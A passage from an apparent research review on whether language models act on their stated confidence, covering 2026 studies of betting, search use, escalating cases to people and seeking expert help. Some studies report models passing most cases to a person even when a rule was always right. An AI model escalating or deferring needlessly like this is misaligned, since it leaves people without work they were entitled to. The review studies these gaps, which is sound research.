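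The acceptance rule makes it easy to work out which side to bet on. If the market's probability of "yes" is 45%, a contract that pays $1 for "yes" costs $0.45. The buyer gains $0.55 if the outcome is "yes" and loses $0.45 if it is "no", so the threshold is 45%. A model that believes "yes" is 60% likely should bet on "yes".

The models' bets matched their stated beliefs at most 79% of the time in any setting, and in many settings the GPT models bet against their beliefs more than half the time. Six of the seven models always picked the right side in a practice bet on a fair coin, so most understood the task. The models also bet on the same side about 90% of the time when the researchers changed how much risk the models should take, so their choices weren't random.

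Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence can shift when the question is reworded, so some mismatch is to be expected. The betting prompt also instructed models to make their own estimate again, this time with the market's probability shown, so a bet may have reflected a new, unrecorded estimate. The only worked example in the published forecasting prompt was a bet on "yes", which may have encouraged the models to bet the same way.

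In another experiment, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool. Pal and colleagues told them that the tool was reliable and that they should search only if unsure. They didn't define "unsure", so they checked only whether models searched more often as their confidence fell. Most did so to some extent, but Mistral Small's searches were almost unrelated to its stated confidence. A further experiment, on pushback, measured confidence with token probabilities and repeated sampling instead of using stated confidence.

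Better-calibrated models did not reliably act more consistently. The table shows how consistency correlated with task performance and calibration across models, using stated confidence. Positive values mean that models with better performance or calibration were more consistent.

| Choice | Correlation with task performance | Correlation with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Betting to maximise expected money | 0.11 | 0.25 |
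| Betting more cautiously (logarithmic utility) | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Searching | 0.53 | 0.69 |

With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so these results can't establish or rule out a strong link. Pal and colleagues also compared ways of measuring confidence. Confidence measured by repeated sampling had an average consistency of 0.61, compared with 0.36 for stated confidence, though both were about equally well calibrated. But the sampling figure comes only from the pushback experiment with three open models, while the stated confidence figure comes from bets and searches, so the difference may be due to the tasks.

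### Estimates, thresholds and stakes

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured estimates and thresholds separately in eight models. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, then chose whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. The prompt included a simple rule for similar cases and how often that rule was right. A model's threshold was the accuracy at which it passed half the cases to a person.

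Thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, so those two would pass most cases on even if the rule were always right. The researchers then removed the accuracy information and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed cases on. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was 75% to 80%. The estimates were largely unrelated to the thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate but still passed most cases on.

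None of these thresholds was necessarily wrong, because the prompt didn't say how bad a mistake was compared with passing a case on. The researchers then told two models that a mistake was four times as bad, which makes the best threshold 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62% of the time without this information, 64% with it, and 79% when it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87% with both the information and longer reasoning. Some apparent irrationality therefore comes from missing information about stakes or too little reasoning. However, the researchers inferred the models' estimates from their actions and never asked them to state their confidence.

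Models can choose badly even when the stakes are explicit. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the penalty for mistakes rose, even when this lost them points overall. Their stated confidence barely changed, which is correct when only the stakes change, so worse confidence estimates can't explain the losses.

In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open models either answer a question themselves or give up points to consult an expert. At the largest penalty, consulting left a model with −0.5 points or less even if the expert was correct, while answering alone earned 0 or 1. The models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions, although no level of confidence, however low, could justify doing so under the scoring rules.

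The models consulted the expert more often when their token probabilities showed less confidence, but they largely ignored the expert's accuracy. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the consultation rate by between −4 and +6 percentage points, whereas the acceptance rule implied an increase of 42 to 72 points. This was partly because the models struggled with the calculation. Given only the relevant numbers and no question to answer, they picked the better option just 59% to 69% of the time. Reasoning was turned off in all of these tests, so the models may do better with it on.

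The same paper tested stated confidence with eight models on trivia questions, using a larger model that was right 64% of the time as the expert. Seven of them consulted the expert more often when they stated lower confidence. The eighth gave practically the same rating every time. The researchers then replaced the models' choices with a rule that compared their rescaled stated confidence with the expert's accuracy minus the penalty for consulting it. This raised scores by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. A rule based only on each model's average accuracy did just as well, so stated confidence on individual questions added nothing to average ability as a guide to when the models should ask for help.

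A model's choice sometimes contains information that its stated probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the probability captured everything the model had inferred about the patient, adding the diagnosis wouldn't help predict who had the condition. This is true however heavily the model weighs missing a case, so that weighting can't explain an improvement in prediction. But adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, though some of the smaller improvements could be due to chance.

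A model can also state a correct belief and act against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) describes three cases in which an agent in a simple maze reported that a direction was blocked, then chose to move that way.

### Newer models

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, cases about kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. For each case they asked for a probability and, in other prompts, for 13 decisions. Some decisions implied the same threshold for acting, one third, in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability exceeded 33%, told that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or told that it could win $2 for every $1 it risked.

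GPT-5.6 Terra used thresholds close to the right one in all three versions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before taking a bet, which may explain part of the mismatch Pal and colleagues found in older models. For the best models, one stated probability predicted their other responses more than 90% as well as all the remaining responses combined did.

The agreement is much closer here than in the earlier betting experiment, but it doesn't show that stated confidence predicts decisions beyond ability. Clear signs of kidney disease would raise both the probability a capable model states and its tendency to recommend a test. These probabilities also concern events in the world, whereas the coding contracts depended on a model's estimate of its own success.

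Smolin and Wilder also had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, stating a probability each time. About half of the variation in their answers came from differences in the reasoning they happened to follow. A model that states 70% in one conversation may reach 40% in the next and bet based on the 40%. Experiments that measure confidence and action in separate conversations avoid priming, but this variation can look like a failure to act on beliefs.

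A comparison of 46 models on the test with guaranteed losses included some newer models, such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest cost, 28 of the 46 clearly consulted the expert on more than 5% of questions, and 16 on more than half. The comparison reports how often models asked for help but doesn't relate this to their confidence. No one appears to have directly repeated the coding contracts or the Metaculus bets on models from the second half of 2026 yet.
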